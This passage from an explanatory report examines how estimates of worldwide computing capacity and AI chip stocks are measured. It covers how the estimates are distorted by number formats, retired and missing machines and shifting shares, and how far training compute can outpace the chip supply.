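| Installed capacity | 1986–2007 | MIPS | General-purpose computers | 17.5 months |
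| Installed capacity | 1986–2007 | MIPS | The same, plus GPUs and chips in other devices | 14 months |
| Installed capacity | 2016–2023 | 32-bit FLOP/s | Servers and supercomputers | 25 months |
| Installed capacity | 2023 to June 2025 | FLOP/s, format uncertain | Servers and supercomputers | under 11 months |
| Installed capacity | 2019–2024 | 16-bit FLOP/s | Nvidia's data-centre chips | 10 months |
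| Additions per quarter | 2022–2025 | H100-equivalents (8-bit) | AI chips from the main makers | 7 months |
| Additions per quarter | since 2024 | H100-equivalents (8-bit) | AI chips from the main makers | 9 months |
| Combined speed | 1993–2008 | 64-bit FLOP/s on LINPACK | TOP500 supercomputers | 13 months |
| Combined speed | 2020–2026 | 64-bit FLOP/s on LINPACK | TOP500 supercomputers | 23 months |
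| Speed of leading machines | 2019–2025 | Mostly 16-bit FLOP/s | Top ten AI supercomputers | 9 months |
| Record capacity of one site | since August 2024 | H100-equivalents (8-bit) | Largest AI data centre | 7 months |
| Capacity for running AI agents | One year, to 2026 | Index | AI chips | 5.5 months |

A count can leave out half of the world's machines and still give the right growth rate, as long as it leaves out the same share every year. It goes wrong when that share changes, or when the same machine gets a different rating:

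measured growth = actual growth × change in the share counted × change in the rating of a given machine

If capacity doubles in a year while the share of it that researchers count rises from 50% to 60%, measured capacity grows by a factor of 2 × 1.2, or 2.4.

### Joining the 2007 inventory to today's AI chips

The inventory for 1986–2007 and the count of AI chips are the best-known totals, so it is tempting to join them. Hilbert and López put the world's capacity in 2007 at about 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> instructions a second. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that companies had bought AI chips equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, each of which performs about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> 8-bit operations a second:

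15 million × 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> = 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations a second

This is 150 times the 2007 figure, which would mean growth of 32% a year over 18 years, or a doubling every 30 months. The inventory had grown 81% a year, so growth seems to have slowed sharply just as companies were building the largest computers in history.

The two totals can't validly be compared, mainly because they cover different machines. The 2007 figure includes PCs, phones, games consoles and the chips in cars and appliances. The later figure includes only data-centre AI chips, which hardly existed in 2007, and excludes the billions of other devices now in use.

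The units don't match either, because an instruction in the Dhrystone test is not equivalent to an 8-bit multiplication. If Hilbert and López's conversion of GPU speeds made application-specific chips look ten times too fast, the same calculation would give growth of 48% a year.

Changing the unit for the later count lowers the growth rate instead. Nvidia's H200 has the same 8-bit speed as the H100, and Epoch AI lists its ordinary 32-bit speed as 67 trillion operations a second. At that speed, 15 million chips perform 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second, five times the 2007 total, and growth falls to 9% a year. The same two counts can therefore give annual growth of 9%, 32% or 48%, depending on the units used.

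Researchers can properly link two series if some machines appear in both, as Coyle and Hampton did with old and new SPEC scores. The inventory ends in 2007 and Epoch AI's count of chip sales begins in 2022, so the two share no years or devices.

World capacity may well have grown more slowly than before for much of this period. AI Impacts' estimate for early 2023 implies that GPUs outside AI servers could perform roughly 3.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s. Adding these to the 32-bit figure raises growth since 2007 from 9% to 19% a year, still far below 81%. However, establishing a slowdown requires evidence from comparable machines.

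### Number formats

A new chip can be much faster than its predecessor at one kind of arithmetic and barely faster at another. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, Nvidia's A100 was twice as fast as the V100, which it replaced, at the arithmetic used in neural networks, but only slightly faster at ordinary 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic.

AI developers have moved from 32-bit numbers to shorter formats in several steps. The Kempner Institute's *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats* describes how Nvidia's Volta chips sped up 16-bit arithmetic from 2017. Nvidia's Hopper chips later did the same for 8-bit arithmetic, and its Blackwell chips for 4-bit. According to Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025), each change spread gradually among developers.

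If halving the number of bits doubles a chip's rated speed, and the change takes four years to spread, the extra growth each year is:

2<sup>1/4</sup> ≈ 1.19, or 19% a year

If the change in format takes three years, the extra growth is 26% a year. If it takes four years, a series that includes the change and grows 2.5× a year would grow only 2.1× a year with the format held constant, doubling every eleven months instead of every nine.

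Epoch AI's totals in H100-equivalents avoid this problem by rating every chip at 8 bits. The effect does appear in the data on AI supercomputers, where the performance of the leading company-owned systems grew 2.7× a year on the usual, mostly 16-bit, measure but 3.0× using each chip's rating for its fastest format. The difference of 11% a year compounds to a factor of 1.9 over six years, about the gain from halving the number of bits once.

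Tensor cores, which many AI chips have, bring a much larger gain than the rule of thumb that halving the number of bits doubles the speed. Epoch AI finds that 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores is on average about 11 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. A series that switched from ordinary 32-bit to 16-bit tensor-core speeds over four years would show an extra 82% growth a year.

Epoch AI's series for Nvidia chips could contain this error, because it uses tensor-core speeds for chips with tensor cores and ordinary speeds for the rest. But Volta, the first Nvidia generation with tensor cores, made up 96% of the total by the end of 2019. Most of the jump therefore came before the series began, so it can't explain the growth of 2.3× a year up to 2024.

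Even a single chip can have more than one speed rating for the same number format. Epoch AI lists the H100 as 59 times as fast with 8-bit whole numbers as with 32-bit numbers, but the speeds used in the calculation above give a ratio of 30. The higher figure probably includes the speedup from a feature that skips zeros, which doubles the rated speed for suitable calculations.

The measured gap between two supercomputers can depend heavily on how many bits the test's arithmetic uses. On LINPACK, which uses 64-bit arithmetic, China's LineShine is 16 times as fast as CHIE-4, a SoftBank machine built from Nvidia B200s. On a related test that allows fewer bits for part of the work, TOP500 lists LineShine at 7.9 exaFLOP/s and CHIE-4 at 3.3, so LineShine is only 2.4 times as fast. A country that bought many machines like CHIE-4 would increase its AI capacity quickly but its 64-bit total slowly.

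Using fewer bits per number produces real gains for neural networks that tolerate coarse numbers, but those gains can't continue for long. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and just two more would reduce each number to a single bit.

Researchers also differ on whether a multiplication followed by an addition counts as one operation or two, according to *Transformative AI and Compute*. Either rule gives the same growth rate if researchers stick to it, but switching from one to two partway through a series would add a false doubling.

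Timing a fixed job, such as training a particular network, would avoid most of these problems. The industry group MLCommons publishes such times, but they go back only to 2017.

### Retired machines

Some totals include every chip ever sold, although people eventually scrap their machines. If sales have grown by a constant factor *g* each year for a long time, and every machine lasts *L* years, the retired share of all capacity ever sold is:

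retired share = 1 ÷ *g<sup>L</sup>*

The formula holds because cumulative sales also grow by a factor of *g* each year, so cumulative sales up to *L* years ago were smaller than today's by a factor of *g<sup>L</sup>*. Everything sold up to then has now been scrapped.

| Annual growth in sales | Retired share, 3-year life | 4-year life | 6-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3× | 2.8% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
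| 2.5× | 6.4% | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| 1.8× | 17% | 10% | 3% |
| 1.4× | 36% | 26% | 13% |

Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the likely life of an Nvidia AI chip at three to six years. With that lifespan and the growth rates of recent years, Epoch AI can skip subtracting retired chips from its total with little error. Doing the same for ordinary servers or PCs would inflate the total considerably.

Retiring old hardware lowers the level of a series but not its growth rate, as long as sales growth and hardware lifetimes stay the same. But if growth in AI chip sales fell from 3.3× to 1.4× a year and stayed there, the retired share of all capacity sold would eventually rise from under 1% to 26%, assuming a four-year life. As that share rose, a running total of sales would increasingly overstate the capacity still in use and hide part of the slowdown.

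There is little evidence on how long chips last. In one study of 18,688 Nvidia GPUs over six years, the average time between failures was 2.9 years per GPU. While training its Llama 3.1 model, Meta recorded 268 GPU-related failures among 16,384 H100s in 54 days, or about one failure per GPU every nine years. A failed chip can often return to service, so chips probably last longer than these figures suggest. But owners may replace working chips because newer ones use less electricity for the same work.

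Epoch AI tested average lifetimes of three and nine years for Nvidia chips. The three-year lifetime lowered the total for late 2024 from about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s, but growth stayed at 2.3× a year. The drop is larger than one would expect from the table, partly because Epoch AI let lifetimes vary, so some chips from the most recent and largest purchases fail after only a year or two.

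Second-hand chips cause the opposite error, because researchers may count them again when they appear in a new data centre. Epoch AI estimates that if companies sell their GPUs after three years, second-hand chips make up less than a twelfth of Nvidia's total.

### Missing and idle machines

No series covers all the world's computers, and some cover much less than their names suggest. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 791,000 H100s and H200s in the third quarter of 2024. At the 64-bit speed of the slower H100 model, these chips had a combined peak of 21 exaFLOP/s, compared with 15 exaFLOP/s for the whole TOP500 list a year later. The 45 systems new to that list had a combined peak of only 1.48 exaFLOP/s, according to The Next Platform.

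The share of AI chips missing from Epoch AI's count is probably too small to distort measured growth much. Suppose that share rose from 5% to 10% over four years, for instance because Microsoft and Meta made more of their own chips. The counted share would fall from 95% to 90%, which would make the measured annual growth factor about 1.3% too low, so a true rate of 2.5× a year would appear as 2.47×.

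The effect is much larger when researchers use data-centre equipment to represent all computers. At the end of 2022, CAICT's series for Chinese servers and supercomputers covered only about a fifth of a rough wider total that includes GPUs in other devices. If the computing power of those other GPUs then grew 25% a year, the series' share had risen to about two-fifths by June 2025. CAICT's series would then have grown 1.9× a year, compared with 1.4× for the wider total.

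Epoch AI's figures can't fill this gap, because its chip count leaves out Nvidia's gaming GPUs and chips for self-driving cars, and its AI hardware database leaves out ordinary processors. Data-centre products have brought in more than 80% of Nvidia's revenue since 2024, so the missing Nvidia chips account for a small part of spending. The processors in phones and laptops, most of which come from other companies, are a larger omission.

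Idle time also reduces computing done but not installed capacity. Companies that have paid tens of thousands of dollars for an AI chip try to keep it busy. If average use across all computers had risen from 7.5% in 2007, the middle of Hilbert and López's range, to 30% in 2025, computing done would have grown 8% a year faster than capacity. No one has measured the worldwide rate of use for recent years, so the 30% is only an illustration.

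### A small part that grows quickly

The world total can speed up even if none of its parts does. Suppose AI chips make up 5% of all capacity and grow 3.3× a year, while everything else grows 1.3×. In the first year the total grows by:

0.05 × 3.3 + 0.95 × 1.3 = 1.40×

AI chips then make up a larger part of the total, so their growth counts for more in the second year:

| Year | AI share at the start | Growth of the total | Doubling time at that rate |
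|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.40× | 25 months |
| 2 | 12% | 1.54× | 19 months |
| 3 | 25% | 1.81× | 14 months |
| 4 | 46% | 2.23× | 10 months |
| 5 | 69% | 2.67× | 8 months |

After three years the growth rate has risen from 1.4× to 2.2×, although AI chips and other computers each grow at the same rate as before. On a logarithmic chart this looks like a break in the trend, and its date depends on AI's starting share. With a starting share of 1%, the same speed-up would come about 21 months later.

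Something similar probably happened in CAICT's series. AI servers' share of the total rose from about half in 2022 to 86% in June 2025, so their fast growth increasingly determined how fast the total grew.

Based on the figures above, the AI share of the world total, including consumer devices, was about 10% at the end of 2022 and 36% in June 2025. If AI servers continued to grow 2.7× a year and other devices about 1.25×, the total would grow about 1.8× in the following year, close to the average for 1986–2007, and about 2.1× the year after, faster than in any period of the inventory.

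This result is fragile, because CAICT's figure for AI servers in 2025 may be in 16-bit arithmetic rather than 32-bit. If so, the computing power of AI servers grew only about 1.7× a year from 2023 and made up 22% of the wider total by June 2025. The total would then grow only about 1.3× in the following year.

### Training compute against capacity

Since 2018 the compute used to train the largest AI models has grown more than 4× a year. Estimates for the world's AI chips range from 2.3× to 3.3×. Both can be true for a while, because training compute also depends on how companies use the chips:

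training compute = rated speed of all AI chips × share used for the run × fraction of rated speed achieved × length of the run

If training compute grows faster than the stock of chips, at least one of the other factors must rise. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* notes that training can't keep taking a larger share of the world's computing power indefinitely.

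AI training started as a tiny share of the world's computing capacity. Running at full speed, the world's computers of 2007 could have done all the arithmetic for training AlexNet in well under a second, so training compute could grow many million-fold without changing how fast world capacity grew.

The largest training runs now use a noticeable part of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI puts the training of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. By the end of 2024, companies had bought 6.7 million H100-equivalents. An H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> 16-bit operations a second, of which a training run might achieve 40%:

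6.7 million × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 ≈ 2.7 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s

5 × 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 2.7 × 10<sup>21</sup> ≈ 190,000 seconds, or just over two days

A 100-day run would then need about 2% of all the chips, or roughly 145,000 H100s. xAI had 200,000 chips at its Colossus site by March 2025, so the estimate is plausible.

From a starting share of 2%, and with runs of constant length, the limits are a few years away:

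| Growth of training compute | Growth of the stock | Growth of the share per year | Years to reach 10% | Years to reach 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2× | 3.3× | 1.3× | 7 | 16 |
| 5× | 3× | 1.7× | 3 | 8 |
| 5× | 2.3× | 2.2× | 2 | 5 |

No company could put every AI chip in the world on one job, so the column for 10% is the more realistic guide. OpenAI, probably the largest user among AI developers, had the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That is about 11% of the 16 million then in operation, assuming a delay of one quarter between sale and use. OpenAI used about half of its computing to serve customers and the rest for research and development. In 2024, most of the research and development computing went to experiments rather than final training runs. If that was still true in 2025, its final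 runs together used less than 3% of the world's AI chips.

A company can therefore enlarge its biggest training run by moving chips from other work, though this leaves fewer for customers and experiments. It can also take a larger share of the world's supply. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. Epoch AI imagines two companies that together hold 20% of the stock and grow 4× a year while the total grows 3×. They would hold 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. From then on they could grow only about as fast as the world total.

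Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing about 4× a year and OpenAI's about 3×. Investment by the large cloud companies has grown about 70% a year, so the two AI companies' share was probably still growing in 2026.

Longer runs can also help close the gap. If training compute grows 4.2× a year and the stock 3.3×, the recent lengthening of runs by about 40% a year more than makes up the difference, and the share of chips used for the largest run needn't rise. But at that pace, run length would grow from 100 days to a year in just under four years. Much longer runs make little sense, because a rival who starts later with better chips and methods could finish first. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from 4.2× to 3.0× a year.

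Construction plans suggest that the largest site's share of the world's AI computing power may soon stop rising. Epoch AI puts the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre in November 2026, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. That is almost 4% of the roughly 40 million sold worldwide, compared with about 2% for the largest site at the end of 2025. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028, which would mean that the capacity of the largest site had grown about 2.2× a year. If the world total grows 2.5× a year until then, Hyperion's share will be about 3%. Training compute could still grow faster if companies split one training run between several sites, which requires fast links over long distances.

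If chip supply keeps growing at its present rate, training compute can therefore probably keep growing 4× to 5× a year for two to seven years. After that, its growth will have to slow to about the growth rate of the stock, unless chip production speeds up. Epoch AI calculates that if the top developers could no longer increase their share, sustaining growth of 4× a year would require investment to more than double annually.

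### Where the series agree

Before about 2008, the estimates that cover many machines are fairly close despite their different units. The TOP500, both versions of the inventory and the rough estimate for 1962–1985 all give doubling times between 13 and 21 months, shorter than the 22 months for transistors on a chip.

Growth in conventional computing then slowed both in SPEC's tests of servers and on the TOP500, which uses a different program on different machines. Koomey also found that growth in computing per kilowatt-hour slowed. A flaw in one test couldn't have caused all of these slowdowns.

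The computing power of AI hardware has doubled about every seven to ten months since 2019, whether researchers measure chips sold, Nvidia's installed stock or the largest machines. Most of these results come from Epoch AI, so they are not fully independent. To estimate Nvidia's stock, for example, Epoch AI divides the company's revenue between chip generations according to their shares in the dataset of AI supercomputers. That dataset covers only about a fifth of the spending, so Epoch AI must assume that the missing machines use a similar mix of chips.

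The Chinese figures are a partly separate check. CAICT's world total for AI servers and the industry ministry's total for China's AI computing have both recently doubled in about eight or nine months. Even if a change of number format affected CAICT's figure, the doubling time for AI servers would be about 16 months, still much shorter than for ordinary servers.

The series also suggest that growth usually sped up or slowed down because people changed how much hardware they bought or combined. This was the main reason that training compute grew faster after 2010, TOP500 growth slowed after 2008, and AI chip sales surged in 2023 and 2024.
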